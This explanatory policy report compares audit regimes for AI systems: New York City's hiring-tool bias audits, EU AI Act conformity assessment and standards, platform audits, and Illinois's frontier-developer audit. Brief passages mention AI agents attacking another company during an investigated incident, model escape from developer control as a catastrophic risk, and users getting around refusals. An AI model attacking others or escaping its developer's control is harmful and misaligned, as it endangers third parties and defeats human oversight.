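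The median matches employers' actual cutoff only if they interview half of their applicants. NYU Langone's figures imply about 29 applications per post, so a hospital that interviewed five people for each would interview roughly the top sixth. The vendor could change which formula applies by slightly changing the product. If the software itself forwarded the top 20 applicants to the recruiter, it would be selecting them, and the auditor would have to report the ratio of 0.33.

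### How many employers posted an audit

Wright and colleagues tested the law from an applicant's position a few months after enforcement began in July 2023. They trained 155 students at Cornell University to search employers' websites and job listings for up to 30 minutes each. Of the 391 employers studied, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

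The sample leans towards professional jobs because the researchers drew most of it from firms that had hired Cornell graduates. They also included employers already known to have posted audits, which would tend to raise the share. But the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent by email.

About 95 per cent of these employers posted no audit, but outsiders can't tell how many of them broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool at all, or may give the score too little weight for the law to apply. It may also be breaking the law, either because it has never heard of it or because it obtained an audit and decided not to publish it. The employer judges for itself whether its tool is covered and does not have to explain its decision, and no formal procedure exists for challenging that decision. Wright and colleagues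 use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law.

When the team wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City.

Few applicants would have found even the audits that existed. The students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average in searches that often failed, and they struggled to tell bias audits from privacy notices and diversity reports. None of the audit reports explained the figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. An applicant also has nothing to compare the figures with. One commenter on the city's draft rule argued that recruiters who skim a CV for ten seconds are biased too and that nobody audits them. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers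 should also have to report results for the hiring process without the tool.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and position. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

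In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues found only nine such ratios among 386, but much of the difference arises because they counted ratios rather than audits. A single audit can contain more than 20 ratios, so a small share of low ratios can affect a large share of audits. Their nine low ratios could have been spread over as many as nine of the 13 distinct reports in their set. The later study also covers many more audits. All of its low ratios were in the results by race or by race and sex combined, with none in the results by sex alone.

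Both samples contain only audits that employers chose to post. Auditors told the researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it off their websites. One reason may be that a low ratio could help someone suing the employer. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool. The share of tools with low ratios is therefore probably higher than in the published audits.

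Missing data makes even the published ratios uncertain. In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or ethnicity of some applicants was unknown, and in several these applicants outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could move a result. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate lies between

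*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

In the earlier example, the tool advanced 120 of 300 women. Suppose there were also 100 applicants of unknown sex. If all 100 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 120 ÷ 400 = 30 per cent, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.6. If the tool advanced them all, the rate would be 55 per cent, higher than the men's. Among the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this method. The assumption is deliberately extreme, since the unknown applicants will rarely all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed instead that those applicants resembled the rest, the share fell to 28 per cent.

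Some audits revealed almost nothing about the tool. About 16 per cent of the reports relied on test data, and in at least one case the auditor created applicants' scores with a random-number generator. Random scores tend to be similar across groups, however the real tool behaves. Other reports pooled several employers' records without showing how much came from the employer that posted the report, so readers could not tell whether that employer's own use of the tool was fair.

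Auditors also made mistakes with a seemingly simple formula. The law compares each group with the highest-scoring one, so no ratio should exceed 1. Yet 54 per cent of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. One auditor added its own verdicts, declaring that tools had "passed" even where most applicants' sex or ethnicity was unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

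Interviews by Groves and colleagues help to explain these weaknesses. Between July 2023 and January 2024 they spoke to 17 people working under the law, most of them involved in auditing. The employer has the legal duty, but the vendor often holds the data, and auditors described vendors that resisted handing it over or cited confidentiality agreements. One auditor said that anyone acting in bad faith could easily pick records that "would give stellar results". Others reported that people still inferred ethnicity and sex from names despite the ban, and one described a client that had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female. Some employers had used another of their own departments as the "independent" auditor, which the rule forbids. These interviews can't show how common the practices were, especially as several auditors with published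 reports declined to take part.

### Enforcement and the Comptroller's audit

The city relied largely on complaints to find violations. According to Wright and colleagues, the law doesn't let the department open investigations on its own initiative or demand an employer's records. But an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her has no reason to complain. When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law.

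In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective". State auditors made test calls to 311, the city's line for complaints and enquiries, and operators misdirected 75 per cent of them. The department received only two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post. Because operators misdirected so many test calls, the low number of complaints is not evidence that employers were complying.

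According to the same post, state auditors found at least 17 potential violations among 32 companies that the department had already checked, where it had found only one problem. The violations were potential because an employer could still reply that its tool was not covered, and one company may account for several of them. Even so, the gap suggests that the department missed problems that a more careful reviewer could find under the existing law.

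The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and DCI Consulting advised employers to expect stronger enforcement. DCI has a commercial interest in that forecast, since it conducted the audits for about a fifth of the reports in the study by Gerchick and colleagues. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, was still citing the Comptroller's findings as evidence of significant gaps in enforcement.

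The text of the law seems not to have changed. An unofficial website reported an amendment in June 2026, but the city's official pages don't show one. In July the rule page still showed the version that took effect on 5 July 2023, and in August DCWP's main page on the subject, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, mentioned no amendment. The council did pass a related measure, the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which orders a study of how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees but does not change what employers must audit or publish.

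### Definition, enforcement or metric

Critics disagree about which fault did the most damage. Groves and colleagues put much of the blame on the narrow definition, and 23 of the 26 employers that replied said they were exempt, which supports that view. Wright and colleagues would cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Both firms in the earlier example would then need an audit. But the present definition gives employers a reason to rely less on the score, as some may have done, and the change would remove that reason.

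The Comptroller's review points to enforcement instead. State auditors found 17 potential violations where the city found one, which suggests the department could have achieved more without a new definition. But the current definition limits what better inspection can achieve. An inspector who finds no audit on an employer's website must still establish how much weight the employer gives the score, and that information is held inside the company. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a covered tool. A register would make missing updates easier to spot, but employers that considered themselves exempt would still not appear in it.

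The choice of metric would be a problem even if every employer complied. A firm whose top 20 applicants included 15 from one group and five from the other could still publish a ratio of 1.0. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report disparities across the whole range of scores and explain which cut-offs employers use.

The definition and weak enforcement probably explain why there are so few audits. The definition looks more fundamental, because it limits what even a diligent inspector can prove. The metric, along with missing and pooled data, explains why the existing audits reveal so little about an applicant's chances. Better enforcement alone would produce more audits with the same defects.

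### What the law built

The law still has a reasonable case in its favour. Before it took effect, employers had little reason to pay an outsider to calculate how their hiring software treated different groups. By late 2024, at least 11 organisations had carried out audits that were published under the law, covering tools from 22 vendors. Some auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues said the work had led clients to document their AI systems for the first time and to discuss openly how they used them. Several clients had at first denied that their tools could be biased, some because they collected no data on ethnicity. One interviewee compared the law to the first pancake of a batch, which usually turns out badly but makes the later ones better.

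Wright and colleagues, who are among the law's sharper critics, also think its most likely benefit is that employers have to pause, measure their results and ask whether they need the tool. The employer that withdrew its software from New York hiring is one example. It is unknown whether its applicants benefited, because the recruiters who replaced the software may be more or less biased than it was.

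The law has also produced public data. Gerchick and colleagues turned the 116 audits into an open dataset, which was possible only because employers had to publish figures for each group. Because the formula is fixed, readers can spot errors, such as a ratio above 1 or a selection rate that doesn't match the counts beside it, without access to the tool or the auditor's files. But employers often erased earlier results by posting a new audit at the same web address, and the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

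## European law: legal duties filled in by standards bodies and auditors

New York City wrote its own formula for the bias audit, whereas the European Union leaves such details to private standards bodies. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, states in general terms what a risky system must achieve, and the standards bodies work out how a company can show that its system has done so. The Act also lets many companies check their own compliance. A seller of hiring software has far more legal duties in Europe than in New York, but may never undergo an outside audit.

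### Which systems need an outside assessor

The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of one, and EU product law requires a third party to assess that product. It is also normally high-risk if its purpose appears in the Act's Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and the courts.

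The provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must complete a conformity assessment before the sale. Under "internal control", the provider does this itself. Otherwise it hires a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated as competent and reported to the Commission. The notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation for the system. The European Commission's online copy of *Article 43* sets out which procedure applies. The table includes an amendment from 2026.

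| System | Procedure | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems other than biometrics, including hiring tools | Internal control | No |
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards | Provider chooses | Only if the provider wants one |
| Biometric system where standards are missing, or the provider has applied only part of them | Notified body | Yes |
| AI in a regulated product such as a medical device | Procedure in that product's own law | Depends on that law |

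When a standard is missing, a company that sells facial recognition can't choose to assess itself, so it faces a stricter procedure. The gap doesn't affect who does the assessment for a company that sells hiring software.

Sellers of biometric systems can choose any notified body, unless the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority or an EU institution. For those customers, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place. Notified bodies already assess medical devices, and they have sometimes failed seriously in that work.

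Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. A manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps that option only if it also follows standards, or Commission specifications, that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI.

The Act's recitals justify self-assessment on the grounds that outside certifiers had little experience with this kind of risk, so their role should be limited at first. Article 43 lets the Commission extend outside assessment to hiring tools and the other Annex III systems later, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies. Judging how well internal control works would be hard without examining a sample of self-assessments, and the procedure itself does not require providers to send these to anyone.

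### A hiring tool goes through the procedure

Suppose the vendor wants to start selling its ranking model to German employers in January 2028, just after the duties for hiring tools begin to apply. It first has to decide whether the model is high-risk. Annex III lists systems intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so the classification depends on the purpose the vendor gives the model. In New York an employer can avoid the audit by giving the score less weight, but that would not help this vendor.

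The Act exempts some systems on the list, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and a model that scores applicants on their work history almost certainly does so. A vendor that claims the exemption must write down its reasons before the sale and register the system in an EU database. In 2026 the EU shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register, and authorities can still ask for the vendor's reasoning. In New York, there is no public record of which employers consider themselves exempt.

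The vendor must then meet the requirements for the model itself, which cover risk management, data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for employers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The vendor must also examine its data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take suitable measures to find, prevent and reduce them. The Act sets no impact ratio or other numerical limit on how large a gap between groups can be.

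To compare ethnic groups, the vendor needs data that European privacy law tightly restricts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, allows providers to use such data for this purpose if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. This could ease a problem in many New York audits, where applicants' sex or ethnicity was unknown. But the vendor must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and must not let other parties access it. Read literally, the ban on access would prevent an outside auditor from checking the calculation against the original records.

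Before it can carry out the assessment, the vendor also needs a quality management system, with written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data and reporting serious incidents. Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, a copy of the legal text, lists three checks. The vendor verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It examines its technical documentation to judge whether the model meets the requirements that apply to it. Finally, it confirms that its design process and its plans for monitoring the model after sale match the documentation.

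If the vendor is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark, and registers the model in the EU database. It has to repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the model. For a model that keeps learning after sale, changes that the vendor planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

This is a first-party audit, as defined in the first section, that the law requires. The vendor whose model had an impact ratio of 0.72 for women could still sell it and, unlike in New York, would not have to publish the ratio. An applicant could still sue under equality law, which the CE mark does not override, but she would first have to suspect discrimination.

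The main check comes afterwards, when national market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation, order corrections and take a system off the market. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two, so a vendor with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000. The deterrent effect depends on how often authorities check the documentation, which is the same weakness that the State Comptroller found in New York.

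### What a harmonised standard adds

A vendor that has to decide what "appropriate" accuracy means can't be sure an authority will agree. Harmonised standards reduce that uncertainty. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations to write a standard for a legal requirement, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the *Official Journal*. Authorities must then presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof onto public authorities, which must show that the system does not conform.

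Standards are voluntary, and a company can meet the Act's requirements in another way and defend its choice. But it has strong reasons to follow a standard, because doing so protects it from having to argue that it complies. For most Annex III systems, the standard therefore shapes what the company checks when it audits itself.

The first harmonised standard under the Act is EN 18286, on quality management systems. Two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, wrote it. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a clearer route to showing conformity, especially with Article 17, which requires a quality management system. A vendor that follows EN 18286 gains a presumption of conformity for how it runs its work, but not for the model itself.

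The European Commission had considered using ISO/IEC 42001 instead. It told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that it rejected the international standard because the standard's concept of risk and overall objective differ fundamentally from the Act's.

### Who writes the standards, and how far they have got

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts, who come from companies, consultancies, universities, public authorities and campaign groups. Seven Commission officials were registered as observers when the Commission replied to the Ombudsman. They attend meetings and explain the law, but they have no vote and do not draft standards.

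Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group whose complaint led to the inquiry, argues that a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission holds no official statistics on who the members represent, but it points to a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint, because an independent expert may be a consultant with industry clients, and consultants need not name their clients, which is part of what the group complained about.

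Groups outside industry hold some influential positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU pays for part of this through grants for standards work of all kinds, which average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the trade unions. Even so, the Commission acknowledges that such groups struggle with the cost and length of the process.

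The Commission requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Its first request, in May 2023, set a deadline of April 2025. The committee missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026. At that point EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard ready, and the rest were still in development.

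Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 in development, which makes the work look further along than it is. The published documents include a report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists, but neither falls within the ten areas where the Commission requested standards. The central draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment only in May 2026.

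CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure to save time, a measure they call exceptional and temporary. A draft normally goes through an enquiry, in which national members and the public can comment, and then a formal vote. Under the measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft with a positive enquiry can skip the vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. A flaw that a trade union spots during the enquiry may therefore remain in the published standard.

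### How the delay moved the law

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, postponed them by sixteen months. The Parliament and the Council cite the late standards, missing guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons. They judged that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much.

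| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on notified bodies; duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other provisions |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems, including hiring tools |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, a year later than first planned |

The committee's missed deadlines did not legally require lawmakers to change the Act's dates. Companies could have complied without standards, and the Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage and preferred to issue guidance. But because lawmakers had designed the Act around standards, the private committee's delays became a strong argument for changing the Act's timetable.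 The duties will apply on the new fixed dates even if the remaining standards are late again, unless lawmakers amend the Act a second time.

Older systems get a longer exemption. If the vendor first sells its ranking model in Europe in November 2027, it can keep selling the model after December without a conformity assessment, as long as it makes no significant change to the design. If it first sells the same model in January 2028, it must complete the whole procedure. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030.

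### Whether standards bodies should decide questions of rights

European product law has relied on standards since 1985. Legislators set the essential requirements for a product, and engineers settle the technical details, such as how thick a cable must be. The AI Act extends this method to discrimination, privacy and other fundamental rights. In a letter to Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission (2025) conceded that this "might appear as a new challenge" for harmonised standards.

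To test the ranking model for "biases likely to lead to discrimination", someone has to choose which groups to compare, which measure to use and how large a gap is tolerable. If the standard sets a minimum ratio of 0.8, JTC 21 has decided how large the gap can be and still qualify for legal protection. If the standard requires each company to set its own limit, the protection could extend to a vendor that chose 0.7. Neither figure would have come from an elected legislature, and rejected applicants, who have the most at stake, have at best an indirect voice on the committee.

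The Commission responds that writing technical specifications takes technical skill and knowledge of the industry, and that companies are the main users of the specifications. It also stresses the checks on the committee. Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, scope and how they fitted together. The Commission can refuse to cite a finished standard, and the Parliament or a member state can object to one it has cited.

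The appeal to expertise is convincing for logging or cybersecurity, where most disagreement is about what works. It is much less convincing for deciding how large a gap between male and female applicants is tolerable, since an engineer can measure the gap but has no special authority to say how much of it applicants should accept. Supporters of standards also argue that committees can keep up with technology better than legislatures can. JTC 21 has so far been a poor example of this, with two missed deadlines and one harmonised standard after more than three years.

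The EU's Court of Justice has come to treat harmonised standards more like ordinary law. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder sued the supplier of crushed rock that had damaged a building in Dublin, and the dispute depended on a European standard for such material. The Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference in the *Official Journal*, so judges can interpret it. The Court also expected the Commission to monitor the drafting closely. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of standards that standards bodies normally sell, including several on toy safety. The Court ruled that the Commission had to disclose them because of an overriding public interest in people being able to read the law that affects them.

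The Commission reads this second ruling narrowly. It accepts a duty to disclose standards it has cited, which now include EN 18286, but argues that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions have no legal effect and can stay confidential. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not the expert's employer. Under the code of conduct, participants need consent to reveal each other's identity or affiliation when they use information from outside the official minutes. A rejected applicant can therefore obtain the finished standard without being able to find out whether the vendor's employees helped write it.

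The Ombudsman, Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, was not satisfied. In April 2026 she asked for a meeting to establish whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards organisations (Anjinho, 2026). In November she asked the Commission to act on the matter (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her requests are not binding. The Commission has also proposed a new regulation on European standardisation, which could change the underlying rules (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026).

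### Outside auditors for the largest platforms

The Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, takes the opposite approach to the choice of auditor. Platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as "very large", because at least 45 million people in the EU use them each month, must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. These companies use machine learning to recommend posts, remove illegal content and target advertisements. The two laws overlap when AI is built into such a platform. Under the Digital Omnibus, authorities assessing that AI start with the platform's risk assessment, safeguards and yearly audit.

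The independence rules resemble those for financial auditors. A firm can't audit a platform if, in the previous year, it sold the platform other services related to the matters being audited. It also can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and answer its questions. The vendor's internal control under the AI Act has none of these protections.

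The criteria are less firm. Some duties are easy to check, such as keeping a public archive of advertisements that shows who paid for each one, but others are open-ended. A platform must assess the "systemic risks" its service creates, such as those to elections or children's wellbeing, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. The law contains no test for whether a change to a recommendation algorithm is effective enough. Under the Commission's detailed rules for these audits, the platform tells the auditor which benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor draws on them when setting the audit criteria. Two auditors can therefore judge two platforms by different readings of the same duty.

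The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty and then gives an overall opinion. A conclusion is "positive" if the auditor has reasonable assurance that the platform complied, "positive with comments" if the platform complied but the auditor recommends improvements, and "negative" if it did not comply. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that met 49 of 50 duties gets the same overall opinion as one that met 20. A reader has to look at the individual conclusions to tell the two apart.

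After any opinion other than "positive", the platform has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. It must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, though it can remove confidential information.

Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024, and large accounting and consulting firms carried out most of the audits. Auditors generally found that a platform complied with most of its individual duties and fell short on some. These findings are most informative for duties with a clear test. For systemic risk, an auditor can much more easily confirm that a platform held the meetings and wrote the assessment than establish that children are safer.

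The Commission's enforcement is only a partial check on the auditors' judgement. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the law, €120 million against the social network X, over misleading "verified" badges, a deficient advertising archive and researchers' lack of access to data. It had opened the case in December 2023 and announced preliminary findings in July 2024, before any platform had published an audit, so published audits can't have prompted the case. In October 2025 it reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over researchers' access to data, and against Meta over how users report illegal content and appeal against decisions.

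Auditors gave no verdict to compare on some disputed duties. The law lets auditors withhold a conclusion if they explain why, and in the first round some did so where the Commission was already investigating. They had reason to be cautious, because a private firm's opinion could influence an open case or soon look wrong. But as a result, the public did not get an outside view of the duties most in doubt.

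### External evaluation of general-purpose models

The AI Act sets separate duties for companies that train general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", which include helping someone build a biological weapon. The Act does not require a yearly outside audit. The details of these duties are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted the Code with input from companies, researchers and campaign groups.

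Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to their own staff. A company can skip outside testing if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe enough, or if the company searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none who qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A company that uses no outside evaluators must justify their absence to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

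Under the first section's definitions, this is an evaluation rather than an audit, because the company itself decides what level of risk it will accept and whether the results fall below it. The code is also legally weaker than a harmonised standard. The Digital Omnibus confirms that a code of practice gives no presumption of conformity, although a provider can rely on one that the Commission has assessed as adequate. According to the European Parliament's research note, by October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write harmonised standards for general-purpose models.

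The AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, instead of accepting the company's evidence. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models.

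## Audits of frontier developers: the Illinois duty and the California framework

Illinois requires frontier developers to undergo a yearly outside audit, whereas Europe leaves outside testing of the most capable AI models to a voluntary code. Levi and colleagues report that Governor Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's opposition to such state laws. Most of the act follows earlier laws in California and New York, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), identifies the audit as its most notable addition. Two months after the signing, California passed two laws that set out how the state will recognise AI auditors and how those auditors must behave, but neither requires developers to hire one.

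### Which developers Illinois covers

The audit duty applies to a "large frontier developer", which the Illinois General Assembly defines as a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company at or below that revenue is exempt, however much it spends on training. The operation count includes any later training of the same model, so a developer that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations to build a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve it has crossed the computing threshold.

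The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. A developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify at the start of 2029, and the duty would apply from around the beginning of April. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

Outsiders should find it easier to see who is covered than under New York City's hiring law. From January 2027, every large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which will publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone can compare that list with the audit reports on developers' websites. A company that wrongly considered itself exempt would be missing from the list, but few companies train models on this scale, so people who follow the industry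 would probably notice its absence.

### What the auditor checks

The auditor checks the developer's compliance with one section of the act, which covers safety planning and disclosure. The developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year. With each new model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments. It must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models inside the company, and it must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

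A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A model that discriminated against female job applicants would fall outside this definition, and so outside the audit.

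The audit also leaves out duties elsewhere in the act. For example, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but the auditor does not have to check that they did. The auditor does have to check whether the developer followed its own plan for responding to incidents, because the framework must contain such a plan.

The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including the abilities it would treat as dangerous, its safeguards, its protection of unreleased models against theft and its use of outside assessors, but the act sets no minimum for any of them. A developer could set its danger threshold so high that no foreseeable model would reach it, follow the framework perfectly and receive a clean audit. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 is just as free to decide which risks it accepts. The Illinois framework is at least public,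 so critics can object to a weak one.

A developer can also weaken a promise that it expects to break. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the auditor would presumably judge its later conduct by the new text. The penalties also give developers a reason to write vague promises from the start, since breaking a precise promise violates the act and it is very hard to catch a developer breaking a promise to test "where appropriate". Lam and colleagues would reject such a vague promise as an audit criterion because nobody can verify it, but an Illinois auditor has to work with whatever the developer wrote.

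The act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", which govern how the auditor works, not how safe a model must be. The phrase comes from financial auditing, where professional bodies publish the standards. American accountants also have general standards for reporting on other subjects, which an Illinois auditor could borrow. These would require the auditor to plan the work, gather enough evidence and document it, but would not help her decide whether a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons is any good.

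### The auditor's qualifications, ties and access

An Illinois auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that brings in such people as contractors could therefore qualify. The state doesn't approve auditors in advance, so the developer is the first to judge whether a firm is competent.

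Neither the developer nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other, but the act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares in the developer would surely count, but it is less clear whether selling it consulting services would. The European law on large platforms explicitly excludes auditors that have recently sold the platform related services.

The Illinois act doesn't settle whether free access to a model gives an auditor a financial interest. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the California State Senate's site, the investigation used about $400,000 in access credits, which OpenAI provided free. An auditor who had to buy that much access would need to charge a much higher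 fee, but one who accepts it free depends on the company's goodwill.

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. It may require her to read them on its premises and restrict her from taking notes or copies. The act doesn't mention the model itself, so an auditor who wanted to run her own tests would have to argue that she needed the model to check compliance. If the developer promised in its framework only that it would run tests, it could reply that its records are enough. The act doesn't assign anyone to settle the dispute. However, the auditor's report must describe the information she reviewed, so a careful reader could tell that she had worked from records.

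### The report, and what the state receives

The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied". If there were material deviations, the auditor must describe and explain them and include any recommendations for better compliance. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has put senior people in charge of the framework and given them enough power. The report also covers the audit's methods, the people who worked on it and any conflicts of interest they had, which helps readers judge the audit itself. The lead auditor signs to certify the results. The act defines neither "substantially" nor "material", so two auditors could reach different conclusions from the same facts.

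The auditor delivers the report to the developer, and the act does not require the auditor to alert the state to any findings. When the developer publishes a redacted copy, it sends the same copy to the agency and the attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself, and nobody reviews them before publication. It may remove whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

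If the agency or the attorney general asks for the report, the developer can redact it. Another clause, however, exempts any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the state from public-records requests, so the legislature evidently expected officials to obtain some. The attorney general could presumably demand one in a lawsuit, and the developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. But the attorney general would first need a reason to sue, and might have to find one in the redacted copy alone.

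### A badly run bioweapons test

Suppose a developer's framework promises one test for bioweapons risk before each release, and the developer releases four models in a year. Each time, its staff ask the finished model fifty questions about making a virus more dangerous. The developer has trained the model to refuse such questions, and it refuses 48 of them. The staff record a low risk, and the developer releases the model.

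This is a poor test of what the model can do, because it measures only whether the model will answer. Users often find ways around refusals, and one who did so here might get expert help. A better test would use a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

The auditor compares the developer's framework with its records. The developer promised four tests in the framework and ran all four, so she can report that it substantially complied and has no deviation to describe. The act calls for recommendations about complying with the law, so she doesn't have to recommend a better test.

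She could still report the flaw when assessing internal controls, for instance by noting that nobody with a background in biology had approved the questions. She might also examine what the developer told the public. If it announced that the model "cannot help anyone build a biological weapon", she could treat the statement as misleading because the test doesn't support it. The developer would answer that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, which the act accepts as a defence. If it announced only that the model had refused 48 of 50 questions, the statement would be accurate, though readers might still draw the wrong conclusion.

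A small change in the promise leads to a very different report.

| Promise in the framework | What the developer did | What the auditor must report | Penalty for breaking the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
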